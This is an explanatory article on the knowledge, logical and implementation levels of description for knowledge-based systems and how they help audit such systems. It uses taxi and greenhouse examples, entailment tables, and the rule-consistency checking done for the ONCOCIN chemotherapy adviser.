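# Levels of description for knowledge-based systems and their use in transparency and auditing

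## The three levels at which a knowledge-based agent can be described

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that acts by drawing conclusions from an explicit store of statements about its subject, called the knowledge base. The part of the program that draws the conclusions is the inference engine. Researchers have built such systems for tasks such as diagnosing infections and configuring computer hardware. Unlike ordinary software, a knowledge-based system keeps facts about its subject separate from the instructions that use them. If a bridge closes, the owner of a knowledge-based route planner adds a statement about the bridge without changing the planning program.

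Textbooks describe a knowledge-based system at three levels. The knowledge level covers what the system knows, the logical level covers the sentences in which that knowledge is written, and the implementation level covers the data structures and procedures that hold and use those sentences. The distinction is useful to anyone who has to check such a system, because a wrong answer can come from a false belief about the world, a badly written sentence or a bug in the program, and each needs a different repair.

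### TELL, ASK and the agent's cycle

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. A knowledge-based agent stores its information as sentences in a formal language. The language's syntax determines which strings of symbols count as sentences, and its semantics determines when each sentence is true. Al-Mustaqbal University's lecture notes *Intelligent Agent* (2024) illustrate both with arithmetic. "X + Y = 4" is a sentence, but "X4Y+=" is not. The sentence is true when X and Y are both 2 and false when both are 1.

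Two operations connect the agent to its sentences. TELL adds a sentence to the knowledge base. ASK poses a question, and the inference engine returns an answer that must follow from the sentences already there. The answer can be a sentence that nobody entered. For example, if the knowledge base contains the sentences "The bridge closes in high wind" and "The wind is high", ASK can return the answer that the bridge is closed.

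In *Logical agents*, the lecture slides for their standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write the knowledge-based agent as a five-line program that runs in a loop. Suppose an automated taxi is at step 7. Its instruments show that it is in San Francisco, and a passenger has asked to go to Marin County. The program turns the reading into a sentence, perhaps At(Taxi, SanFrancisco, 7), and TELLs it to the knowledge base. It then ASKs which action to take at step 7. The inference engine uses the knowledge base to derive an action, say crossing the Golden Gate Bridge. The program TELLs the knowledge base that it chose this action at step 7, moves its counter to 8 and passes the action to the part of the taxi that drives.

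The second TELL is easy to overlook, and the three-step version of the loop in *Knowledge-Based Agents*, slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, omits it. Without it, the knowledge base has no record of the crossing. At step 8 the engine could not infer from its own past action that the taxi should now be in Marin County, and would depend entirely on the next instrument reading. A reviewer would also lose the record of that action, since the numbered sentences serve as a log of what the agent perceived and did.

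In the declarative approach, designers TELL the taxi's knowledge base what it needs, sentence by sentence, before the taxi takes any passengers. The procedural alternative, as Loyola Marymount University's *Knowledge-Based Agents* describes it, puts the reasoning into hard-coded subroutines. A procedural taxi might drive just as well, but an outsider would have to work out from the code what assumptions about bridges were built into it.

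### One taxi, three descriptions

Russell and Norvig set out the three levels in the 1995 first edition of their textbook, using a taxi as their example. At the knowledge level, the taxi knows that the Golden Gate Bridge links San Francisco and Marin County. "Knows" is a technical term meaning that the taxi has this information available when it chooses what to do, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

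At the logical level, the taxi has a sentence in its knowledge base:

Links(GoldenGateBridge, SanFrancisco, MarinCounty)

*Links* names a relation between three things, and the words in brackets name the things. These names resemble English for the convenience of human readers. An engine would reason the same way if the sentence were R17(a, b, c), as long as every other sentence used the same substitutes.

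At the implementation level, something in the computer's memory stands for that sentence. It might be a string of characters in a list of strings. Çankaya University's *Knowledge and Reasoning* repeats an example in which it is a "1" in a three-dimensional table, with one dimension for road links and two for the places they join. With two bridges and three places, the table has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cells, and the "1" is in the cell for Golden Gate Bridge, San Francisco and Marin County. A program that uses the list has to read through the strings to find a way out of San Francisco, while one that uses the table can go straight to the right cells. But the table can take a lot of memory, since a thousand links and a thousand places need a billion cells, nearly all of them holding 0.

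Later editions of the textbook use two levels. The taxi now has the goal of taking a passenger from San Francisco to Marin County, and it knows that the bridge is the only link between them. Anyone who knows this can predict that the taxi will cross the bridge, whatever happens at the implementation level. Russell and Norvig's slides also name only the knowledge level and the implementation level, and describe the latter as the data structures in the knowledge base and the algorithms that manipulate them. George Mason University's *Logical Agents* slides, which are keyed to the second edition, use the same two levels. The older scheme is still taught, though. A more recent version of the UMBC slides keeps all three levels and replaces the taxi with an "autonomous vehicle".

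The older three-level scheme is more useful for checking a system. The sentences are the part of the system a reviewer can read, and a two-level scheme has no separate name for them.

### What it means for an answer to follow

So far the word "follow" has carried much of the weight. Logicians give it an exact meaning. A set of sentences *entails* another sentence if that one is true in every possible situation in which all the sentences of the set are true. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a small exercise in the letters A, B and C. With meanings that suit the taxi, it becomes:

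1. The bridge is open or today is a weekday.
2. The ferry is running or today is not a weekday.
3. The bridge is open or the ferry is running.

The knowledge base contains sentences 1 and 2, where "or" allows for both. To check whether it entails sentence 3, we consider three facts, each of which can be true or false, giving eight possible situations.

| Bridge open | Ferry running | Weekday | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
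|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | false | true | false |
| no | no | yes | true | false | false |
| no | yes | no | false | true | true |
| no | yes | yes | true | true | true |
| yes | no | no | true | true | true |
| yes | no | yes | true | false | true |
| yes | yes | no | true | true | true |
| yes | yes | yes | true | true | true |

Sentences 1 and 2 are both true in the fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth rows. Sentence 3 is true in all four rows, so the knowledge base entails it. The knowledge base does not entail that the bridge is open, because the bridge is shut in the fourth row.

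Entailment is a relation between sentences that holds whether or not any program finds it. An inference engine is *sound* if it derives only what the sentences entail, and *complete* if it can derive everything they entail. An engine that derived "the bridge is open" from sentences 1 and 2 would be unsound, even if the bridge happened to be open.

Incompleteness is harder to notice. Sentence 1 amounts to the rule that if today is not a weekday, the bridge is open, and sentence 2 to the rule that if today is a weekday, the ferry is running. An engine might apply a rule only when the knowledge base already contains the rule's condition. Nobody has TOLD this knowledge base what day it is, so the engine applies neither rule and never reaches sentence 3. It has derived nothing false, but the passenger hears that no way across is known. Resolution, a different method, cancels a statement in one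 sentence against its denial in another and joins what remains. It cancels "today is a weekday" against "today is not a weekday" and derives sentence 3 in one step.

Checking the table row by row is a sound and complete method for sentences as simple as these. It is also slow, because each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows, and thirty facts give more than a billion. Much of the work of building inference engines goes into avoiding the need to check every row.

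Soundness matters because, as the UMBC slides point out, the agent often has only its sentences to go on and no independent access to the world against which to check a conclusion. But soundness guarantees only that true sentences lead to true conclusions. If the ferry company has dropped its weekday service, sentence 2 is false, and a sound engine will carry the error into its conclusions. Al-Mustaqbal University's notes address how anyone knows that a knowledge base is true of the real world, and give the simple answer that the agent's sensors make the connection. That explains how the agent knows the taxi's position, but not the ferry timetable, which a person typed in.

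It is also easy to mistake common knowledge for something the sentences entail. By the definition, "The temperature is 100 degrees" does not entail "Water is boiling", although Çankaya University's slides present the pair as an example of entailment. Water at 100 degrees in a sealed pressure cooker does not boil, so the first sentence can be true while the second is false. The entailment requires further sentences about pressure and boiling points. Human readers supply these without noticing, but an engine has only what someone has put in.

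### Why anyone would want three descriptions

The term "knowledge level" comes from the computer scientist Allen Newell. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981), the text of a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, starts from the layers engineers already used to describe computers: physical devices at the bottom, then circuits, then logic, then programs. Each layer is defined both in its own terms and in terms of the layer below, and Newell thought it essential that the two definitions agree. This lets people work at one layer while knowing almost nothing about the others, as many programmers do with electrical circuits. Newell proposed one more layer above programs, which describes an agent only by what it knows, what it wants and what it can do.

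Likewise, a dispatcher can predict the taxi's route from what it knows and where it is going, without knowing how the *Links* relation is written. An engineer who replaces the list of strings with a table to make the taxi answer faster should not have to change any of its logical sentences. According to Çankaya University's slides, the choice of implementation matters greatly for efficiency but is irrelevant to the two levels above.

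That is right as a design goal, but it holds only under certain conditions. A 0 in the table could mean that no bridge joins two places, or only that nobody has entered a sentence about them. In the list of strings, a missing sentence means only that nobody has entered it. If the engineer's new program treats every 0 as a "no", changing the storage gives the taxi thousands of beliefs that it did not have before.

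A program's speed can also affect whether a knowledge-level description of it is accurate. Newell mentions the well-known puzzle of covering a chessboard with dominoes, each two squares in size, after two opposite corners have been removed. A program that represents the task as all the ways of laying dominoes would need centuries to reach an answer. One that counts colours finds at once that the task is impossible, because every domino covers one square of each colour, and removing two corners of the same colour leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A knowledge-level description that credits the first program with the answer will predict its behaviour wrongly, because that program has not yet found the answer.

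The other reason to keep the descriptions separate is that each can be wrong while the others are correct. If the bridge has closed for repairs and nobody has updated the taxi, the sentence says exactly what the designers believed and the memory holds that sentence, but the belief is false. Or the belief may be true and the sentence well written, but a bug in TELL puts the "1" in the cell for another bridge.

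Faults at the logical level are subtler. Anyone who knows that a bridge links San Francisco to Marin County also knows that it links Marin County to San Francisco. A knowledge base that contains Links(GoldenGateBridge, SanFrancisco, MarinCounty) does not entail the reverse unless another sentence makes *Links* work in both directions. A taxi agent without that extra sentence can take a passenger to Marin County and then fail to find a route back.

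The UMBC slides contain a real example, evidently by accident. In the game they use, an agent explores a cave and must avoid pits and a monster called the wumpus. The slide states the rule in English as "a cell is safe if it has neither a pit nor a wumpus." The formula for the first cell is OK11 ⇒ ¬P11 ∧ ¬W11, which means that if the cell is safe, then it has no pit and no wumpus. This is the converse of the rule, and a sound inference engine could not use it to conclude that the cell is safe. The formula for the next cell mistakenly has OK12 in place of P12, so it reads OK12 ⇒ ¬OK12 ∧ ¬W12. This implies that if the cell is safe, then it is not safe, which entails that the cell is not safe, whatever the cave contains. The lecturers plainly knew the rule, but an agent with a flawless inference engine would still act on the formulas as written.

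Newell observed that errors at a lower level produce behaviour that cannot be explained at the higher level. For example, the behaviour of the taxi stranded in Marin County makes no sense as long as its owner describes it as knowing that the bridge joins the two places. To explain it, the owner has to go down a level and read the sentences in its knowledge base.

### Other names for the levels

Other authors draw the levels differently. Newell has a single symbol level beneath the knowledge level, and it covers both the sentences and the data structures and programs that realise them. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed another scheme in *Vision* (1982), which he explained using a cash register. His computational level describes what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The cash register adds, because addition matches how prices ought to combine. The algorithmic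 level covers the representation and the procedure, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry. Marr uses the term "implementation level" for the physical machinery, such as toothed wheels or transistors, rather than for data structures and programs.

| Subject of the description | Russell and Norvig (1995) | Newell | Marr |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system knows | knowledge level | knowledge level, which adds goals | computational level, roughly |
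| Sentences | logical level | symbol level | algorithmic level |
| Data structures and programs | implementation level | symbol level | algorithmic level |
| Circuits and devices | no separate level | several hardware levels | implementation level |

The word "implementation" can cause confusion because Russell and Norvig use it differently from Marr. They mean mainly data structures and the programs that work on them, most of which Marr would put one level higher, at the level of the algorithm. Two people can therefore agree that a fault lies "at the implementation level" when one means a badly indexed table and the other a failing chip.

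The levels in the top row match only loosely. Marr's computational level applies to a cash register, but few people would find it helpful to say that a cash register knows things. Marr's level also includes the reason why addition suits shopping, which a list of what a system knows does not provide. Newell's knowledge level fits only systems whose behaviour one can predict from their knowledge and goals. Newell denied that ignoring detail yields a higher-level description of every machine, since an arbitrary electronic circuit need not have a description as a program. He offered the existence of the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that might turn out "dead wrong".

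The two levels in the middle of the table, Newell's symbol level and Russell and Norvig's logical level, also differ. Newell treats logical sentences as one kind of representation among many, so a system can have a symbol level without containing any. Russell and Norvig assume, in describing the logical level, that the system contains such sentences.

### What an audit asks

An audit is an examination of something against stated criteria, by people independent enough of its makers to report unfavourable findings. Under ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems, an audit should also be systematic and documented, and its findings should be based on evidence. For a knowledge-based system, the criteria might be a medical guideline, a tax code or the designers' own specification. Transparency here is the extent to which an outsider can find out what the system contains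 and how it works, and it limits what an audit can establish.

An auditor will first want to know what the system treats as true. Printing the knowledge base gives only part of the answer. For example, sentences 1 and 2 in the taxi's knowledge base entail sentence 3, which isn't in the printout. The auditor therefore has to query the system with ASK as well as read the printout, and the quality of the replies depends on the inference engine.

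Auditors also want to know why the system reached a particular conclusion. At the logical level, the explanation is a chain of steps that starts from stored sentences, and a reader can check each step by hand. Auditors would have to examine the implementation to find out whether the program actually took those steps or reached the same conclusion through a bug.

The hardest thing to establish is what the system would do in cases nobody has seen. Test drives cover only the situations the testers thought of, while entailment covers every combination of the conditions that the sentences mention. The table above shows that the passenger has a crossing in every combination of bridge, ferry and calendar that makes sentences 1 and 2 true. An auditor who trusts the two sentences and the engine can rely on that without waiting for each combination to occur. The assurance extends only to what the sentences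 mention. If a street fair blocks the road to the bridge and the knowledge base has no sentence about street fairs or blocked roads, the auditor cannot tell from the table where the taxi will go.

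## Stating what the system knows and what it wants

To call an action wrong, an auditor has to compare it with the one the system should have taken. An audit of a knowledge-based system therefore starts with a written description, in ordinary language, of what the system should know and what it should achieve. Everything beneath that description, from the stored sentences down to the code, has to satisfy it. Newell described how to derive a particular action from such a description in his address on the knowledge level, which he gave at Stanford in August 1980 and published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982.

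### The agent and its one law

At the knowledge level, a system is an agent with goals, actions and a body. The body is the equipment through which the agent affects its surroundings. Even if that equipment is a complicated robot arm, the description includes only the fact that the agent can move it. A goal is knowledge of a state of affairs, and it differs from the agent's other knowledge only in that the agent tries to bring that state about. Newell gives the remaining knowledge no structure and no size limit, and the agent never forgets any of it.

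An agent works on knowledge, just as a circuit works on voltages and a program on symbols. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs its behavior. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People routinely apply this principle to one another. In one of Newell's examples, someone waiting at a restaurant can't understand why a friend hasn't arrived, since she knows where the place is and promised to come. The person waiting is puzzled only because they have already worked out, from the friend's knowledge and goals, what she should have done.

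"Selecting" an action here means putting it on a list of candidates. If two actions both lead to the goal, both go on the list, because nothing in the goal favours either. If A₁ is the set of actions that lead to one goal and A₂ the set that lead to another, an agent with both goals chooses from the actions in both sets, A₁ ∩ A₂. Physical limits restrict what the agent can do, but they affect what it selects only if it knows about them.

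Newell then defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle yields the agent's behaviour. He concedes that this definition may look perverse and defends it with the example of a chess position. A good player who knows the position knows whether the queen can take a certain pawn, whether it could if the bishop moved, whether a pin would block an attack, and so on without end. No memory could store all the answers. A chess program stores a board and procedures for working out the answers it needs, and its knowledge is everything the two together could produce.

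Newell follows the usual practice in artificial intelligence of treating all knowledge as open to error, whereas philosophers traditionally reserve "knowledge" for justified true belief. An auditor using the word in Newell's sense can therefore write that a system "knows" something false.

### Deriving the action a system should take

In Newell's account, knowledge specifies what a symbol structure, such as a stored table or a set of sentences, should be able to do. If the designers of a speech recogniser say that a table holds knowledge of how neighbouring sounds alter one another, they are claiming that some process can use the table to make the choices that knowledge calls for, even if they have not written that process yet. A tester can check this by finding a case in which the knowledge matters, working out the right choice by hand and seeing whether the finished system makes it.

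Consider a controller for a greenhouse. It can open the roof vents, which costs almost nothing, or run an electric cooler, which is expensive, or do nothing. The grower's specification gives it two goals: to get the air below 30 °C within 20 minutes whenever it is hotter than that, and to spend almost nothing on electricity. On a particular afternoon the controller knows the following:

1. The air inside is at 34 °C.
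2. The air outside is at 21 °C.
3. Opening the vents brings the inside air to 4 degrees above the outside air within 15 minutes.
4. Running the cooler lowers the inside temperature by 6 degrees within 15 minutes.

| Action | Temperature after 15 minutes | Known to reach the first goal | Known to reach the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the vents | 21 + 4 = 25 °C | yes | yes |
| Run the cooler | 34 − 6 = 28 °C | yes | no |
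| Do nothing | not known | no | yes |

Opening the vents or running the cooler would serve the first goal, and opening the vents or doing nothing would serve the second. Only opening the vents serves both, so the controller should do that. If its log shows that it ran the cooler, the auditor has a discrepancy to explain.

The vents may have stayed shut because the controller did not know the outside temperature. Newell gives such explanations a precise meaning. When people say that a chess program can't avoid a tie because it doesn't know the rule about repeated positions, they mean that no amount of work by its present procedures on its present data could lead it to the right move, but that adding the missing knowledge would. In the greenhouse, the auditor can TELL the controller the outside temperature and run the same afternoon again. If the vents still stay shut, the explanation was wrong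 or incomplete.

Newell also warns that a programmer repairing a system may get the right action merely by rearranging its procedures, without adding any statement to the knowledge base. The programmer has then probably built some of their own knowledge into the procedures. For example, a greenhouse programmer might make the controller always try the vents before the cooler. That order depends on the belief that the air outside is usually cooler than the air inside, but someone reviewing the repair won't find that belief in the knowledge base.

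This definition of knowledge could let an auditor explain away a discrepancy. If an observer may ascribe whatever fits the behaviour, an auditor who has read the log can ascribe to the controller a goal of running the cooler, and the discrepancy disappears. Newell objects to a similar move in decision theory. If an agent is given a complete set of preferences over every choice in every situation, the theory will always pick an action, but only because the preferences already contain the choices. The agent's knowledge of its environment then plays no part in selecting the action, and Newell says that this "abandons the enterprise".

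An auditor can avoid fitting the description to the logged cases by taking the system's knowledge and goals from the specification, the guideline or the law before opening the log. The auditor may have good reason to revise the description afterwards, but the revised version can then be tested only on new cases, because it has been fitted to the old ones.

### Crediting a system with everything that follows

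The figure of 25 °C follows from the second and third statements about the greenhouse together, although none of the four statements contains it. An auditor who assumed the controller knew only the statements as written could not apply the principle of rationality, which applies only when an agent knows that an action leads to a goal. Newell therefore says that an agent with a set of logical sentences knows everything that can be inferred from all of them together.

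The rule is absurd if taken literally, because it implies that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows every theorem that follows from them, including those that took mathematicians centuries to prove. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. The standard formal model of belief, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, has this problem. In that model, an agent believes whatever is true in every situation that it regards as possible. The agent therefore believes everything that its beliefs entail.

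Contradictions cause a worse problem, because every statement follows from an inconsistent set of sentences. A single undetected contradiction would give the greenhouse controller "knowledge" that each of its actions achieves each of its goals, so the description would permit any action.

Newell accepts that real agents fall short and replies that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is a good guide to whether people can find their own bedrooms or add a column of figures, but a poor one to whether someone still remembers a telephone number they have just looked up, or what a student can deduce from new axioms in a few minutes. He anticipates the objection that any failed theory can be excused as approximate, and answers that a lower level of description, the symbol level, explains how the agent searches for conclusions and why it misses some. In a 1990 book, quoted in Augusto's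 *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (2021), he used the approximation as a measure of intelligence: "A system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system."

An auditor can measure how often the controller lives up to its description. If the auditor writes out 200 situations in which the sentences entail a definite answer, and the controller finds 188 of those answers in the time allowed, it lives up to its description in 94% of the cases tried. That figure is useful, but the grower cannot use it to predict which answers will be missing on a hot afternoon, and Newell's reply is little help with that. Adding some facts about processing to the description can help. Newell observes that people do this with one another when they allow for forgetting, or assume that someone under stress will not have thought a matter through.

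Levesque (1984) gave a more exact treatment in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, which criticised the Hintikka model and offered a replacement that computers could handle more easily. An agent's implicit beliefs are everything that follows from what it holds to be true. Its explicit beliefs are a smaller set, for which the logic uses a weaker notion of what follows. Motta (2002), in *The logic of knowledge bases*, a review of a book by Levesque and Gerhard Lakemeyer, explains that this weaker notion works by allowing a sentence to be true, false, both or neither.

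Take two sentences from the greenhouse:

1. The outside air is cooler.
2. The outside air is not cooler, or opening the vents will help.

In ordinary logic, it follows that opening the vents will help. But in a situation of the new kind, "the outside air is cooler" can be both true and false while "opening the vents will help" is not true. Sentence 1 is true there, and so is Sentence 2, because its first half is true. The conclusion therefore does not follow in the weaker sense, and it remains an implicit belief.

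Motta reports that giving up such steps allows very fast procedures for deciding what a system explicitly believes, even when the language is rich. The loss is serious, because almost any inference engine can take the step in the example. Explicit belief is therefore too low a standard for most audits, while no engine with limited time can be sure of meeting the standard of implicit belief. A realistic specification sets a standard between the two and limits how long the system may take to answer.

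### When knowledge and goals do not settle the action

An observer may be unable to predict even a perfect reasoner. Newell illustrates this with Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king catches his daughter's lover and sends him into an arena with two identical doors. One door hides a tiger, and the other hides a beautiful lady whom he must marry if he finds her. The princess finds out which door is which and learns that the lady is her chief rival. She signals to her lover to open one of the doors, and he obeys at once. Stockton ends the story without revealing which door it was.

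A complete description of the princess's knowledge would not answer the question. She wants her lover to live and she wants no one else to have him, and there may be no higher principle that ranks the two. Newell insists that the dilemma is hers and not a defect in the theory. She did choose, but that doesn't mean anyone could describe how she chose in terms of what she knew and wanted. He calls this feature of the knowledge level "radical incompleteness" because it can affect whole ranges of behaviour that only a lower-level description can explain. A complete description at any of the levels below, by contrast, determines what the system will do, given its starting state and inputs.

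The same problem arises in the greenhouse on a hotter day, when the air is 35 °C inside and 31 °C outside. Opening the vents now leaves the inside temperature at 35 °C, while the cooler brings it down to 29 °C. Only running the cooler meets the first goal, and only opening the vents or doing nothing meets the second. No action meets both, so the description does not determine what the system will do.

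Newell mentions other principles one could add, such as preferences between goals, expected values for uncertain outcomes, and rules for keeping the worst possible loss small. If the grower ranks the plants above the electricity bill, for example, that preference settles what to do on the hot afternoon. But Newell denies that anyone could extend the list to cover every case, because for some choices no state of knowledge would determine the action.

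The greenhouse controller will still do something on the hot afternoon. If nobody has ranked the goals, its choice may depend on which goal comes first in a file. The auditor can't call the choice wrong, because the specification doesn't define a right one, but can report that the specification leaves the case open and that an incidental detail of the program currently decides it. Similarly, when several actions remain on the list, the system may take any of them, and a tester who expects a particular one is testing for a goal that nobody stated.

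### Defining a knowledge base by its answers

According to his colleague Daniel Bobrow, Newell's main regret about the knowledge level was that nobody had worked it out in technical detail. Levesque had at least done so for the knowledge base, in *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984). The paper defines a knowledge base by what people can tell it and ask it, and leaves open what data structures it uses. Newell's description can be used to test what a whole agent does, but Levesque's leaves out goals and actions, so it can be used to test only the answers that the knowledge base gives.

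In the later version from Levesque and Lakemeyer's book, as Motta explains it, the knowledge base is always in some state of knowledge. One can picture this state as the set of all situations compatible with what the knowledge base has learned. TELL and ASK each take a sentence and a state. TELL returns a new state, and ASK returns yes or no.

Suppose the greenhouse has a north vent and a south vent, each open or shut, which makes four possible situations. Someone TELLs the knowledge base that at least one vent is open. This rules out the situation in which both are shut and leaves three. ASK now returns yes to "a vent is open", because that is true in all three. It returns no to both "the north vent is open" and "the north vent is shut", because each is false in at least one of the three. Next, someone TELLs the knowledge base that the south vent is shut. This leaves only the situation in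 which the north vent is open, so ASK now returns yes to "the north vent is open".

The two answers of "no" mean only that the knowledge base does not know the sentence to be true. A careless auditor could take them to mean that it knows the sentence to be false. *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* therefore extends the language so that one can also ask the knowledge base about its own knowledge. The question "Does it know whether the north vent is open?" gets a no before the second TELL and a yes after it. Motta's example is a system that knows that Mary has a teacher without knowing who the teacher is.

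Newell discusses an example by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that shows how such questions can catch a subtle fault. Someone tells a program that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number and that Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number. Asked whether Pat knows Mary's number, it should answer that this is unknown, because Pat may not know that the two numbers are the same. A program that treats the numbers as interchangeable will correctly conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but will also wrongly conclude that Pat knows it to be hers.

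The definition is especially useful when an engineer replaces one knowledge base with another. One version might store the sentence "the north vent is open or the south vent is open", while another might store a table of the three situations in which that sentence is true. The two count as the same knowledge base if they give the same answer to every question after every series of TELLs. An auditor can run one script of TELLs and ASKs on both, although no script can include every possible question. Motta also mentions a theorem that, for a finite knowledge base, ordinary logical sentences about the world are always enough to carry out TELL and ASK, even when the questions concern what the system knows. A reviewer therefore does not have to learn a special logic to read what is stored.

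### Whether knowledge can be specified apart from its task

Some AI researchers would reject describing a knowledge base without saying what it is for. Bylander and Chandrasekaran argued in 1988 that the problem and the reasoning method chosen for it strongly affect how people represent knowledge. Their reasons were that the task largely determines which kinds of knowledge the builders should encode, and that the builders must encode it in a form the method can reason with efficiently.

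Guarino, in *Understanding, Building, And Using Ontologies*, replied that the second reason concerns encoding and therefore belongs to the symbol level. Only the first reason applies at the knowledge level, and it means only that some facts are relevant to a task and others are not. A fact can be relevant to a task without being specific to it. People who drive, maintain, troubleshoot and repair cars can all use the same description of how a car is built, as long as it is detailed enough. Guarino acknowledges that such a detailed description takes more work to produce than one made for a single task.

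Van Heijst, Schreiber and Wielinga (1997) replied to Guarino in *Roles are not classes* and returned to the question of whether the problem exists at the knowledge level. According to Guarino, they had once defended separating subject knowledge from problem-solving knowledge, but practical experience had made them less confident about it.

Guarino's distinction is sound, but his concession matters more for auditing. A greenhouse description that records each vent as open or shut is enough for controlling the temperature but useless for planning repairs, which requires facts about motors and hinges. If the grower starts using the same knowledge base to schedule repairs, every sentence the auditor approved may still be true, but the approval doesn't cover the new task. This objection is weaker against Newell's form of description, because an auditor who lists the system's goals has already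 named the task.

### Goals and assumptions that nobody wrote down

Suppose the auditor finds that the greenhouse controller ran the cooler on 40 mild afternoons when opening the vents would have been enough. A random fault would probably have scattered these afternoons over the year, but all 40 fall between May and August, and the staff say the controller was right. Whitefly come in through open vents in those months. The grower had a third goal, keeping the insects out, which nobody had put in the specification although everyone on the site knew about it. Departures that all go the same way, and that experienced people defend, are a good sign of an unstated goal.

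Writing down the insect goal reveals a conflict among the three goals. On a mild afternoon in the whitefly season, the temperature goal selects the vents and the cooler, the electricity goal selects the vents and doing nothing, and the insect goal selects the cooler and doing nothing. Any two goals share an action, but no action satisfies all three. The grower now has to say whether insects matter more than electricity, a question that did not come up under the shorter specification.

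Unstated assumptions about the environment are harder to detect, because the system can pass every test while relying on one. The third statement in the greenhouse example describes the effect of opening the vents and depends on the assumption that they can open safely. In a gale, the controller opens them as the description requires, and the wind tears them off. The actual action matches the derived one, so an auditor who compares only actions will record a success despite the bad result. The log has to include what happened afterwards, so that the auditor can check the predicted 25 °C as well as the command to the vents.

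If a vent jams, a controller with no statement about jamming will keep selecting the vents, because a physical limit affects an agent's selection only if the agent knows of it. The log then shows a different trace, with the same command at every step and a temperature that does not fall.

Newell's explanation of how observers predict agents also suggests why auditors overlook such omissions. An observer can predict what an agent will do by imagining having its goals in its surroundings, without a theory of how it works. This works well between people because they share a great deal of common sense. But an auditor who imagines standing in the greenhouse during a gale would leave the vents shut without noticing that this required knowledge about wind, and so would never think to look for that knowledge in the description. A tedious but simple remedy is for auditors to derive each action on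 paper, citing a numbered statement for every step, and to treat any step without a number as an assumption that someone has to write down or reject.

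## Reading and checking the encoded sentences

Once an auditor knows what the greenhouse controller should do, they can read the sentences that should make it do so. Many knowledge-based systems store these mostly as rules, each with a condition and a conclusion, such as "if the air is hotter than 30 °C, open the vents". Because rules have a regular form, a program can compare them before the system has handled any cases, and even before the inference engine is finished. The program can find rules that contradict or repeat one another and situations that no rule covers, but it cannot determine whether the rules are true or mean what their English wording suggests.

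### Conflicts, repetitions and gaps

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, defined the basic faults while building a checker for a system that advised doctors on chemotherapy. The same faults can occur in the rules of a greenhouse system.

Two rules are in *conflict* if both apply in the same situation and their results are incompatible. If one rule opens the vents when the air is hotter than 30 °C and another shuts them when the wind is above 60 km/h, the two conflict when both conditions hold. Two rules are *redundant* if they apply in the same situation and have the same result. One rule *subsumes* another if both have the same result but the second has extra conditions. "If it is hotter than 30 °C, open the vents" subsumes "if it is hotter than 30 °C and sunny, open the vents", because the shorter rule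 applies whenever the longer one does. A *gap*, or missing rule, is a situation that calls for a conclusion that no rule supplies. If one rule covers temperatures above 30 °C and another covers those below, there is a gap at exactly 30 °C.

A reader can find the conflict between the two vent rules by comparing their conditions, without testing the system in a hot gale. Suwa and colleagues point out that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors.

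### Eight combinations for one drug dose

The chemotherapy system, ONCOCIN, advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment plans. Some of its rules specified when to lower a dose. Rule 75, for example, sets the dose at 75% of the previous one at the start of the first cycle after an aborted cycle, unless the patient's blood counts warrant a reduction.

The checker groups the rules that set the same quantity for the same drug in the same chemotherapy. For each group, it lists every combination of the conditions in the rules and finds which rules apply to each combination. Suwa and colleagues use the example of the rules that set the dose of cytoxan in a chemotherapy called CVP. Someone had just added one rule to this group and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the changes had introduced errors.

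Seven rules set the dose, using three parameters. NORMALCOUNTS is "yes" if the patient's blood counts do not require a lower dose. CYCLE is the number of the current chemotherapy cycle, and SIGXRT is the number of cycles since significant radiation. CYCLE and SIGXRT could be any whole number, but only the value 1 appears in the rules, so the checker treats all the rest as "other". Each parameter then has two values, which gives eight combinations. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

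| | NORMALCOUNTS | CYCLE | SIGXRT | Rules that apply, with the dose | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 80: 250; 76 (default): previous dose + 50 | none |
| C2 | no | 1 | 1 | 667 and 67: 250, reduced for low counts | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | 1 | other | 76 (default): previous dose + 50 | none |
| C4 | no | 1 | other | no rule | gap |
| C5 | yes | other | 1 | 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower; 76 (default): previous dose + 50 | none |
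| C6 | no | other | 1 | 600: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower; 69: the same, but reduced for low counts | conflict |
| C7 | yes | other | other | 76 (default): previous dose + 50 | none |
| C8 | no | other | other | no rule | gap |

The conflict in C6 affects the patient's dose. If the previous dose was 200 and the blood counts require a cut to 75%, rule 600 gives 200 and rule 69 gives 150. For a patient with a body surface of 1.8 square metres, that is 360 mg or 270 mg of a toxic drug. An auditor would suspect rule 600 first, because it gives the same dose as rule 82, which is for patients with good counts, and so makes no allowance for low counts. Only the treatment plan or an oncologist can confirm which rule is wrong. Suwa and colleagues found that conflicting and redundant rules in ONCOCIN generally had the wrong drug or chemotherapy attached, which put them in the wrong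 table, so rule 600 might be correct for another drug.

The redundancy between rules 667 and 67 does no harm in C2 as long as the rules agree. But if the treatment plan changes and someone edits only one of them, they will conflict.

The gaps, C4 and C8, both concern patients who need a smaller dose because their blood counts are low. For each gap, the checker can write out the condition of the missing rule in English, leaving the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

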